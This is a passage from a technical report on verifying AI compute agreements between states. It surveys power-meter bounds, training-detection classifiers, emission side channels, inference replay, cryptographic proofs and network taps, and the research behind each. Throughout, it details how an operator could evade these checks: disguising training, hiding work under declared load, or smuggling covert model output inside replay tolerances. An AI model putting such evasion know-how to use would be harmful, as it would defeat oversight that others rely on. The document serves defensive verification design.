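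At 42% of capacity, the chip performs about 131 trillion declared operations per second. That much honest work could draw from 144 to 287 watts, a gap of 143 watts, and uncertainty about overhead widens the gap to 184 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, 184 watts could power 361 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The hidden work can exceed that capacity only because it uses the faster format.

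| Declared share of capacity (*h*) | Energy limit | Room limit | Bound (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Permitted work thus gives hidden work measurable cover. Up to 42% of capacity, each additional lawful operation widens the honest range and leaves more energy unexplained. Beyond that point, declared work leaves less room for hidden work, and a chip fully occupied with declared work has none. A moderately busy data centre is therefore harder to check than an idle or completely full one, and data centres are normally moderately busy. The planning figures quoted earlier for an H100, 30% to 45% of peak, are close to the worst point on the A100's curve.

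### How much a real operator could hide

The figure of 1.16 is a ceiling, reached only if the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all take their most favorable values at once, which may not be possible in any real schedule. It is also based on the manufacturer's peak speeds. At the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, the ceiling drops to 0.91.

To find a lower limit on how much work could be hidden in the worst case, they built pairs of ten-second runs on a second A100. Both runs in a pair did the same declared work and drew nearly the same energy, but one also did hidden work. The verifier's test accepted the cheating run in every pair. The most work hidden this way was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, when declared work took up about 22%. That is a little over half of the 0.72 that the formula allows at that level. For a verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number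 format, the worst case on this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure is far too large for an agreement that requires 99% of capacity to be explained.

The bound shrinks if the verifier knows more, or if it can assume more about the hidden work.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound at its worst point |
|---|---|
| The meter reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| As above, and hidden work also uses 16-bit arithmetic | 0.66 |
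| The meter reading, the format and the true energy cost of the declared work | 0.34 |
| As above, and each hidden operation costs at least as much as in two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| As above, and the chip was running throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The last three rows do not build on the 0.66 figure. The researchers justify that figure by assuming that the hidden work is training a frontier model, which would very probably need 16-bit arithmetic. A state that has already trained its covert model does not need 16-bit arithmetic, because operators often run finished models in 8-bit formats or smaller. The verifier therefore could not safely use the 0.66 row for covert inference.

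The verifier would measure the energy use of the declared work by rerunning it on its own hardware. The figure of 0.34 assumes that this measurement carries over to the operator's chips with a small error, and that the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the work. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1, and no method of reading the operator's clock is ready for use. The researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might eventually read it.

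The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on what counts as hidden work. In the earlier rows, the operation that uses the least energy is multiplication by zero, which computes nothing useful. The researchers therefore measured one layer of Pythia, an openly available language model with 6.9 billion parameters, processing real text in a mostly 8-bit form. Each operation used between 2.5 and 3.2 picojoules, so a spare joule could power only about a fifth as many hidden operations. The researchers do not suggest that all useful work needs this much energy. A different model or program could use less, which would raise the bound again.

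This assumption matters most for a covert model, and it is uncertain in both directions. The declared work in these tests was matrix multiplication that kept the arithmetic units busy. Generating text involves much more memory traffic, which the researchers expect to have a larger effect on the energy used per operation. That would increase the energy used by each hidden operation if the covert model generates text, and widen the range of honest readings if the permitted model does. In the situation this agreement must address, both models would be generating text.

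If the best-case figure of 0.059 held across the 2 million chips in the earlier illustration, the unexplained capacity would equal 118,000 chips at full speed, nearly six times the 20,000 in a 1% remainder. About 70% of the 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead, so a trusted sensor inside the facility that measured overhead directly could reduce the figure to about 0.03.

The single-chip result may not hold across a fleet. All the measurements come from one model of chip, the A100, in one cluster, although the energy readings agreed to within 2% or 3% when the researchers repeated the tests on three more A100s. The researchers used the chip's built-in energy counter. A meter on the supply cable would also register cooling and power conversion, which would add to the uncertainty about overhead. In a real facility, the operator also decides how to divide declared work among thousands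 of chips, and the researchers leave the bound for that case as an open problem.

The calculation adds up energy over the whole period and ignores how power rises and falls from moment to moment. Tracking these changes adds little to an estimate of the number of operations, but it can help identify the kind of work being done.

### Recognising training

Three studies from 2026 tested whether a verifier could recognise training from such patterns. The sensor was inside the chip, on its power cable, or at the entrance to the facility, depending on the study. A sensor farther out is harder for the operator to falsify, but its signal is less detailed.

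In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as physics simulation and cryptocurrency mining. A program that learned from these examples distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings at a time. When they left one type of chip out of the examples and tested on it, accuracy was above 99% on undisguised runs.

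They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector against each disguise, ending with 20 families of disguise. The detector caught every family it had learned from. To imitate an operator with a new idea, they also removed one family at a time from the examples and tested the detector on it. Accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises whose designers had not studied the detector, but was 87% and 43% on the two families whose designers had seen how it worked. Training spread over several chips was the easiest to catch, at 99.6% or better, because the chips have to communicate. This is encouraging, since large training runs always use many chips.

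The detector also wrongly flagged 3.06% of readings from permitted work. By the formula given earlier, if one 30-second window in 10,000 contained training, only about three flags in a thousand would be correct. Waiting for many flagged windows would not rule out an unusual lawful program that caused a false alarm in every window.

All of these results also assume that the readings are genuine. An operator with full control of its machines could report figures from a permitted job instead, so Rahman and Tajdari assume protected hardware that would prevent this. A second meter would also help. On one desktop computer, they compared the chip's readings with those of a plug-in meter at the wall. Some of the disguises made the computer's ordinary processor work much harder, and the wall meter recorded extra power that the chip's readings did not include.

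In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) bypassed the operator's software by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded the current ten million times a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings cover 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. For each test, Gargiulo and Kulp removed every recording of certain models from the classifier's examples, then tested it on those models. Its average score across the three classes, counting each class equally, was 0.955 out of 1. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so a verifier might be able to use a much cheaper recorder.

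Training stood out mainly because the chip updates the model's weights, a step that inference lacks. Memory speed limits this step, so the current dips and its rhythm changes. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings in which they disguised training in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the models where they measured it. A classifier trained on three of the disguises was then tested on the fourth. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time and the other 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this lower rate to at least 98%.

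This method is difficult in practice because it needs a probe on every chip and somebody to guard it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered a meter on the whole facility instead. The chips in a large training run compute together and pause together to exchange results, so their combined power rises and falls about once a second. The frequency of this cycle drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down, so the researchers adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to track a faint signal whose frequency changes.

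In tests on simulated power readings, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in a five-minute recording, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average over no more than half a second. Many ordinary meters report only once a minute or once an hour, which is too slow for this method.

At five-minute intervals, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest facility. The researchers therefore used a test that combined evidence from successive recordings and raised an alarm only when enough had accumulated. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation. Only one of eight kinds of disguise hid a large share of the recordings. Its strongest form escaped notice in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the combined test still caught 44% of such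 runs within an hour and 87% within a day. The other 13% would mostly have stayed hidden however long the verifier watched. In an experiment with a small language model, the disguise increased the computation needed to train the model to the same standard by 93%.

This is good evidence that a meter can make hidden training costly, but weaker evidence that it would work in a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with recordings. Their detector also responds to any steady rhythm of about the right speed, which they note can have innocent causes, including servers that process long prompts in bulk and the chips' own power controls. It would also detect any small training runs the agreement allowed, and the meter would be a poor guide to their size. An operator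 could have a lawful reason to install batteries that smooth its power draw, and the verifier would then need another meter between the batteries and the chips.

### Permitted inference in the tests

None of the three studies included recordings of a busy public AI service, even though such services make up much of the permitted background. Rahman and Tajdari say their data lacks inference for many users at once. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, "inference" means only the first stage, in which the model reads a prompt but generates no text. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated recordings.

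Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) provide better data in *LLM-PowerTrace*. They measured the power draw of A100, H100 and H200 chips ten times a second while the chips served language models. Across 405 runs, they varied the number of simultaneous requests, the length of prompts and replies, and how requests arrived, including a replay of traffic from a real service.

These recordings show that inference can also make power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. When a fixed number of requests is always in progress, they tend to start and finish together, and so does the group that replaces them. The power pattern then repeats at an interval roughly equal to the time it takes to answer one request. For long replies, this interval is much longer than the one seen in training, but for short replies it could fall within the range of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds that Kimpson and colleagues' detector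 searches. Real users send requests at less regular times, so the effect may be weaker in practice. A verifier would still want to measure false alarms on the facility's own lawful traffic before relying on the published rates.

### A covert model in use is also inference

If all of these problems were solved and a verifier could separate training from inference without error, it would learn a good deal about whether a state was building a new covert model, but almost nothing about whether the state was running one it already had.

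A perfect classifier would correctly label both a running covert model and the permitted model on the next rack "inference". In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the detector is meant to raise an alarm when training replaces declared inference. If a covert model replaced the declared one, the facility would still be running inference, which the detector is meant to pass.

The classifiers' design makes this worse. Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from the part of their classifier that separates training from inference, so that it would not memorise particular models. Gargiulo and Kulp's features do not depend on signal strength either. These choices were sensible because a classifier that works on unfamiliar models has to rely on what all models have in common, but a verifier looking for a covert model needs the differences between them.

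Detecting training is still worthwhile because a state that cannot train in secret can covertly run only the models it had when the agreement began, and their advantage should shrink as permitted models improve. This protection is incomplete because much of reinforcement learning is inference, and the three studies focus on the ordinary kinds of training in which weight updates come at regular intervals. If a state enters the agreement with a finished model in storage, the verifier has to determine whether the model running on the chips is the declared one.

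### Recovering a model's design from its emissions

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from computer security research on how a spy might steal a company's model. Each layer of a model performs its own sequence of arithmetic and memory reads, which leaves traces outside the chip.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, picked up these traces by radio. A chip's memory clock and voltage regulators constantly give off weak radio signals, which vary in strength as the chip reads from memory. Using an antenna and a program trained on examples, the team reconstructed the design of models the program had not seen before. They identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings, such as width, with 94.0% accuracy. The tests used five high-end consumer graphics cards and 141,000 runs, and the method worked through walls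 and from up to six metres away.

Other signals carry similar information. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used power and temperature readings available to any ordinary user of a machine. From these they worked out the layers of publicly available transformers (the design behind nearly all language models) and the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that relate words to one another. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) used small delays on a shared chip to tell known language models apart about 90% of the time.

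Rahman and Tajdari also describe an earlier tool, WAVE, that is closer to what a verifier needs because it distinguishes families of inference workload. It did so with 87% to 93% accuracy, using 24 detailed counters inside the chip. Reading those counters increased the running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, so a verifier could use the tool for occasional spot checks but not for constant monitoring.

Physical traces can therefore reveal more than the difference between training and inference. If a prover declared a model with 32 layers and the emissions clearly showed 80, the verifier would have strong grounds for suspicion. But a verifier's task is harder than a spy's in some respects, because a state with a covert model would try to produce misleading signals and a spy's victim does not. Xiao and colleagues also recorded single computers. Their tests do not cover the much harder setting of a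 hall where thousands of chips radiate together, each serving many users and holding only part of a large model.

### Power and model size

An agreement might set its limit by model size, such as the number of parameters. If larger models simply drew more power, a meter could roughly indicate a model's size without any need to reconstruct its layers.

Wang and colleagues' recordings suggest that a power meter cannot show how large a model is. They served models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Larger models drew more power, but so did longer prompts and more simultaneous requests, and all three effects stopped at the chip's power limit. Past that point, more work slowed replies without changing the power draw. A small model with many users can therefore draw as much power as a large model with few.

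Energy per token tends to rise with model size, because a larger model needs more arithmetic for each token, but it also depends on how many requests the chips handle at once. Going from one request at a time to 256 cut the energy per token by a factor of between 17 and 72, while a 70-billion-parameter model has about nine times as many parameters as an 8-billion one. Unless the verifier knows how many requests the chips were handling together, differences in traffic could easily hide the effect of model size. The number format of the weights also changes the energy per token.

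A verifier that knew the traffic would be in a better position. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study for data-centre planners, models a serving chip's power from the traffic and the operator's set-up. Traffic determines when the chip switches between reading prompts, generating text and idling. The set-up, including the type of chip and how many chips share the model, determines the range of power in each state. Trained on measured examples, the study's tool generated realistic power patterns for new traffic, with a typical error in total energy below 5% for most set-ups.

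A verifier could in principle use the same approach to predict the declared model's signature for the kind of matching Baker and colleagues propose. If a model several times larger had answered the requests, the chips would probably have used much more energy or taken much longer than predicted. A difference of a few per cent would be within the margin of error. The test would also depend on accurate traffic records.

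Size is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Xiao and colleagues recover a model's architecture, meaning its layers and their dimensions, but not its weights. Two models with the same architecture can differ greatly in ability if one has had much more or better training. A state could take a permitted model, train it further in secret before the agreement began, and run the improved version in place of the original. The improved version would have the same architecture and number of parameters, and it would read the same amount of memory for each token. Its different weights might change the energy use slightly, since the energy an operation uses depends on the numbers in it, but none of these studies tested whether an instrument could detect that difference in a working data centre.

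## Re-running a sample of declared inference

A verifier can learn little from a power meter about which weights are on a chip, but every token a model generates depends on its weights. A verifier that has the declared model can therefore rerun a recorded request on it and compare the result with the recorded answer. This is called *replay*, and Baker and colleagues' accounting methods also rely on it to check declared work.

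### From record to comparison

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, set out a full procedure. They had a different crime in mind, in which an intruder controls a company's inference servers and smuggles the model's weights out inside ordinary replies. A verifier checking a state could follow the same steps:

1. For every request, the operator records the input, the output, the version of the model and software, and the settings. The settings include the seed, a number that fixes all the random choices made while the model writes.
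2. The verifier picks some of the records at random.
3. An isolated machine runs the picked requests again on a trusted copy of the model.
4. The verifier compares the results and investigates any large discrepancy.

For the third step, the verifier feeds the request and the recorded reply into the model together. At each position, it checks which token the model would have chosen next, given the recorded text up to that point. A model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it, so if the verifier had the model write a new reply and it departed from the first at one word, everything after that word would differ too. Checking the recorded reply is also typically three to ten times faster than writing a new one, because the chips can work on all positions at once, as they do when reading a prompt.

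For this procedure, Rinberg and colleagues assume a complete, tamper-evident log in which every output has a matching input. They also assume that the adversary can neither predict nor influence which requests the verifier picks, since it could otherwise behave honestly on those requests alone. Under an agreement between states, the prover would keep its own log, so it would have to make each record unalterable at the time of use, for example by handing over a commitment, before the verifier chose which requests to re-run.

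### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

detection probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the example of an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. A verifier that checks 3,200 records has a 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The formula does not include the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

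Rarer misreporting takes more checks to detect. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 of 10 million daily workloads were covert, or 0.01%. If the prover had logged all of them under a permitted model's name, the verifier would need 32,000 checks for a 96% chance of finding at least one. With 3,200 checks a day, it would have a 27% chance on any one day and a 96% chance over ten days, provided that the covert use continued.

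The formula assumes that replay detects every false record it tests, and that the verifier draws each record separately. But Cankaya's 3,200 records come from 50 batches, each a group of 64 requests that the chips process together. All the requests in a batch normally go through one model, so covert use of a different model would tend to make every record in a batch false. If 0.1% of batches were false, a random draw of 50 batches would include a false one only about 5% of the time. The verifier would have a better chance of finding a false record if it drew each of the 3,200 records from a different batch.

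Above all, the false records must be in the pool that the verifier samples. If a prover never logs its covert model's work, *p* is zero, and no number of checks will find that work.

### Why identical requests give different answers

AI chips often give different results for the same request, so the comparison can't be a simple test of equality. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that public services vary their answers even when the user tells them always to choose the most probable token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times under that setting to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different replies.

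The main cause is rounding. Chips keep only a few digits of each number, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds down to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101.

A model performs billions of such additions for every token. The software chooses their order partly based on how many requests are in the batch, which changes from moment to moment with traffic. The type of chip, the number of chips sharing the model and the software version also affect the result. Most differences are too small to change the chosen token, but when two candidates are nearly tied, a small difference can change which one is chosen, and the reply then continues from different text. *Understanding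 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem worst in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

A prover can therefore offer an innocent explanation for small mismatches in its records. If the verifier accepts mismatches up to some limit, it also accepts dishonest ones below that limit. The verifier can try to set the limit as low as honest variation allows, or collect enough information to reproduce the rounding exactly.

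### Tolerating small differences

Karvonen and colleagues took the first approach. Before each token, a model gives every candidate a score. Widely used serving software called vLLM adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest total. Because the noise comes from the seed, a verifier that knows the seed can regenerate it. For each recorded token, the verifier then calculates

margin = (score + *T* × noise) for the verifier's top token − (score + *T* × noise) for the recorded token

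Here *T* is the temperature, which controls how much the noise affects the choice of token. The margin is zero if the two tokens are the same, small if rounding changed the outcome of a near-tie, and often large if the operator did something other than the declared inference. The verifier averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

The team tested this on three open models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, using about a million output tokens for each set-up. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The researchers then made one change at a time. When they stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the method distinguished altered from honest runs almost perfectly within 300 tokens, roughly the length of a short reply. A subtler change, storing some intermediate results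 in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The method was less sensitive when honest runs came from several hardware set-ups, because the range of acceptable results was wider. For the 30-billion-parameter model, it could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare, large margins restored much of the sensitivity, as did using the operator's type of chip.

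The declaration must also state the number format. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* (2026) applied the method to three small models and found that it wrongly flagged legitimate 4-bit versions when the reference copy was at full precision. When the reference copy was in the same format, the false alarms disappeared, and the method still flagged every maliciously altered model.

Knowing the seed makes the test hard to fool, because usually only one token is acceptable at each position. A simpler test checks only whether the recorded text was plausible for the declared model, and Karvonen and colleagues showed that an operator could defeat it by adjusting one setting. Statistical tests on a public service don't need the seed, but they leave an operator much more freedom.

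A second version of the method does not need the seed. While the model runs, the operator saves a compressed summary of its internal values, which the verifier later compares with its own. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. An earlier scheme, *TOPLOC*, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues' version needs 25% to 75% less data for the same accuracy. However, matching summaries show only that the declared model processed the text, which a different model may have written. This is a serious weakness if the verifier suspects that a stronger model wrote the answers, so it would want the seeded test as well.

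Rinberg and colleagues estimated how much hidden information an operator could still send under the seeded test. If the verifier would accept any of *n* tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ *n* bits of hidden information. They added up these limits for replies to 500 prompts. For the largest of their four models, the total was less than 0.5% of what unchecked replies could carry, which would slow a thief more than 200-fold. The paper reports a false alarm rate of 0.01% for this result in its main text, but up to 1% in its abstract.

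*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* converts the 0.5% to about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each could carry 40 megabits of hidden data per second. At about 17 bits per token, that is more than 2 million tokens of a covert model's output every second. This is a worst case, in which the prover controls every reply and uses all the freedom the test allows. Even so, a tolerance low enough to frustrate a thief could still be high enough for a state that only wants to get its covert model's answers out of the building.

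### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya took the second approach and found that most of the apparent randomness came from differences in conditions. Unmodified serving software on rented Nvidia chips gave results that were identical to the last bit whenever the conditions were the same, even on different physical cards of the same type. The exceptions were certain routines for models stored in whole-number formats, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a running total in whatever order they finish.

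An operator that avoids such routines can make its results reproducible by logging five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format used
- how the model is divided among chips, both for reading prompts and for generating text
- the versions of all software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

The first four seldom change while a service is running, and the fifth adds one whole number to the log per step. If the service mixes reading and generating in the same step, the log must also record each request's stage and length. The verifier still needs the seed and the other sampling settings to reproduce the token choices.

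With this information, a verifier can check whether a record matches exactly, and the prover can no longer blame a mismatch on rounding. The rounding errors also become useful evidence, because they depend on the hardware and software that produced them.

Exact replay would ordinarily require the same type of chip that the prover used. To avoid this, Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of an AI chip. In tests on parts of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it reproduced every captured value from four Nvidia chips (the A100, L40, L40S and H100). One test covered 71 million values. The program also reproduced a complete pass through the model's 36 layers. A verifier could therefore check records from an H100 without owning one or trusting its manufacturer.

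The program still has gaps. On the H100, Nvidia's standard software sometimes uses a proprietary routine for inputs shorter than about 250 tokens, and in a test with 100 tokens, 38% of the values in one step did not match. The program also does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. Cankaya expects that supporting them will require no new kinds of arithmetic, and all but one of those in the hardware tests gave repeatable results.

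Another way to get reproducible results is to make the chips add in the same order whatever the batch size. This used to slow inference noticeably, and Cankaya puts the loss of speed in Thinking Machines' version at about 20%. Fixed-order routines slow down all requests, including those that do not need reproducible results, so *LLM-42*, a system from Microsoft Research, aims to reduce the slowdown through scheduling. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported minimal overhead for the fixed-order routines in its V4 model. If that holds for other operators, a state would have little reason to say that reproducible inference is too slow. However, fixed-order routines remove a clue to hidden work, because the results no longer depend on the batch size.

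### Proofs that avoid running the model again

A cryptographic proof could let the verifier check an answer without running the model. The operator would publish a commitment to its weights and attach a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it. The strongest proofs cover every step of the calculation, which makes them very slow to produce.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose checking only a few steps, chosen at random. The operator commits to all the internal values the model computed on the way to its answer. The verifier then picks one value in the output layer, one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the input. At each stage, the operator reveals the weights and values involved, and the verifier checks that

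value = φ(sum of each incoming value × its weight)

where φ is a fixed function that is part of the model's design. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the team compared this with zkLLM, a system that proves the full calculation.

| | zkLLM | Anchuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's main cost | 388 seconds to prove | 5.8 milliseconds to commit |
| Size of proof | 183 kilobytes | about 3.4 megabytes |
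| Verifier's time | 2.36 seconds | 12 milliseconds |

The shorter check works because a different model computes different values almost everywhere. The team compared the basic version of Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5% on average. The internal values differed measurably on every path tested, but the comparison used only 25 short texts. The team also tried several ways to forge a convincing set of values, and all failed.

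Catching an operator that invents the answer and the internal values, rather than running another model, remains an open problem. Such an operator could confine the inconsistency to a single value, which one random path would find with a probability of at most 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of values in the widest layer. For a layer of 4,096 values, the main width of Llama-2-7B, that is about 0.02%. Checking more paths would raise the chance but also enlarge the proof. Anchuri and colleagues have not shown that their method can stop such an operator when the model generates text. For now, replay gives stronger evidence, but it requires a trusted machine and a copy of the weights.

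### A stronger model behind declared answers

Replay is well suited to catching substitution, in which a covert model answers in place of the declared one. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this directly, since their altered set-ups all used the declared model in some form. But they detected even slightly altered versions within a few thousand tokens, although these often produced the same token as the unaltered model more than 95% of the time. A different model's tokens would normally differ far more often.

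Replay should also help when the state has secretly trained a permitted model further, which the power meter could not detect. The new weights would give different scores. If the extra training affected only certain tasks, most ordinary answers might still match, so the verifier would have to sample enough records of the affected tasks to find evidence.

A mismatch does not prove cheating. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone found it. They also cite tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version in how they used software tools. Under an agreement, honest operators with such faults would fail replay too. Many operators also speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Neither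 Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues tested replay on such systems.

### Work that never entered the log

A covert model that runs alongside declared work leaves the logged answers genuine, so all of them pass.

Checking batch sizes is a partial remedy. Suppose the logged batch size is 32, but the chip processed 40 requests together. The eight unlogged requests can change the order of additions for the other 32. If they do, an exact replay with a batch of 32 will give slightly different numbers, and the verifier will know that the logged size was wrong.

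In Cankaya's tests, this clue was absent in several situations:

- When the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the batch size made no difference to the results.
- When it generated text, some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results.
- When another type of chip repeated the calculation without imitating the original's rounding, the difference between chips hid the effect.
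- When the verifier used the shortcut of processing all positions at once, the effect disappeared even on the same type of chip.

Fixed-order routines remove this clue to batch size, so an agreement might have to forbid them or require some other record of batch size. A verifier checking batch sizes also can't use the low-compute replay that tolerates small numerical differences, though that replay is good enough for catching substitution.

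A more basic limit is that re-running declared batches would not normally reveal a covert model. All the requests in a batch share the same weights, so an unlogged request in a declared batch is extra use of the declared model. A covert model has its own weights and would normally run in separate steps, which leave the declared batches unchanged.

Verified batch sizes could still expose such a model indirectly, through compute accounting. Large batches use chips much more efficiently than small ones, as the drop in energy per token in Wang and colleagues' recordings suggests. A prover that wanted to hide capacity would therefore have a reason to claim that it served its customers in small, inefficient batches. If exact replay showed that the batches were larger, the verifier could calculate more accurately how much chip time the declared work had needed and count the rest as unexplained,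 though replay would not identify the covert model itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* likewise leaves hidden computing inside a data centre to separate checks on how the chips are used.

### Cost, confidentiality and use

Checking a sample is cheap. Cankaya's 3,200 records average 6,000 tokens each, including the prompt. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, at two operations per parameter, replaying them takes

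2 × 10¹¹ × 3,200 × 6,000 = 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

An AI chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, would finish re-running the sample in under three hours. Cankaya estimates that the raw arithmetic would take about three ordinary processors a day. Imitating the rounding of AI chips would probably multiply the number of processors by at least ten. A much heavier programme, with 32,000 records of 100,000 tokens each, would need about 275 processors before accounting for rounding. Even thousands of ordinary processors would cost little compared with a fleet of 2 million AI chips.

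Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the replay machine needs the model's weights and the users' requests, which are among the things companies and states most want to hide from rivals. Karvonen and colleagues note that outsiders cannot use their method on a model whose weights are secret. The replay would therefore have to run on the jointly vetted computers that Baker and colleagues propose. Imitating the prover's type of AI chip in software could make those computers easier to agree on, since they could then use ordinary processors. Anchuri and colleagues' proofs do not solve the confidentiality problem either, because each one reveals some of the model's weights and internal values.

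The published trials of replay are small. Karvonen and colleagues released software that works with vLLM and used it to check a few outside companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme in real-world settings, but give no further details. Operators have a commercial reason to adopt replay, since it would have caught faults like Anthropic's much sooner. But a verifier checking a rival state cannot trust the log it is given the way a company looking for its own bugs trusts its own.

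## Recording everything that enters and leaves a data centre

A covert model is of little use to its owner unless its answers leave the data centre, and almost everything that leaves it travels along a few optical fibres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four colleagues, presents a design for a device that records the traffic on those fibres. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) then includes the device in a complete system of checks.

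Replay cannot find work that the prover left out of its log. A *network tap* copies the traffic on a cable, so the verifier can keep its own log and the prover has to match everything that crossed the cable to declared work. Replay would then expose a covert model's answer sent in place of a declared one, and an answer sent as extra traffic would match no declared job. The prover could still try to hide the answer within permitted traffic, and much of the design is meant to minimise the room for this.

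The covert model's weights also have to enter the data centre. The taps record incoming traffic, so the prover would have to account for a very large file, unless the model was already in storage when the verifier fitted the taps. Cankaya proposes optional memory wipes, and estimates that one would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives.

### Why totals reveal too little

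A simpler scheme would check only totals, such as the number of operations used for training or the share of computing that goes to inference. The overview argues that these totals reveal very little about whether a state is following the kinds of rules it might agree to. Cankaya's examples of such rules include reporting every model to an independent body, running only approved models (even inside the company that made them), and not using AI for forbidden purposes such as covert influence campaigns.

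Suppose 5,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips run inference. If the operator moves 500 of the inference chips from a permitted model to a covert one, inference still uses half of the cluster, and the total number of operations may hardly change.

Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (one run of data through a model, which adds a token to a reply) and ties it to particular chips at a particular time. The hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. A system that could detect this by re-running the recorded work would also detect an unapproved model, because the approved model would not reproduce the recorded answers. Cankaya treats the requirement as a working assumption and asks other researchers whether it is too ambitious.

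Totals of chip time are still useful. If a covert model worked for a month and sent out one page, a tap would record almost nothing, but the model would have used a month of chip time. Compute accounting might reveal the missing time if the model used enough of it.

### One request, from the cable to the audit

Suppose an official asks a permitted model to summarise a document. The request arrives encrypted, and the operator's equipment decrypts it at the entrance to the data centre. It then passes the tap on its way to the chips, mixed with other users' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands. The tap divides this stream into groups of packets without sorting it, and computes a *hash* of each group's content, a short string that would change completely if a single character of the content changed. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the content. The tap hashes the summary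 in the same way when it leaves the data centre.

The verifier receives only the hashes. Each hash commits the prover to the original record, because a different record substituted later would have a different hash. The prover keeps the traffic itself, along with an index showing, for example, which run of hashes covers the reply to a certain request. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the tap hashes the encrypted version and the prover stores the keys.

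Weeks or years later, the verifier may pick some of these hashes at random. The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier sends the chosen hashes into a sealed computer room over a link that carries data in one direction only.
2. The prover supplies the matching traffic, the index entries and the settings needed for replay.
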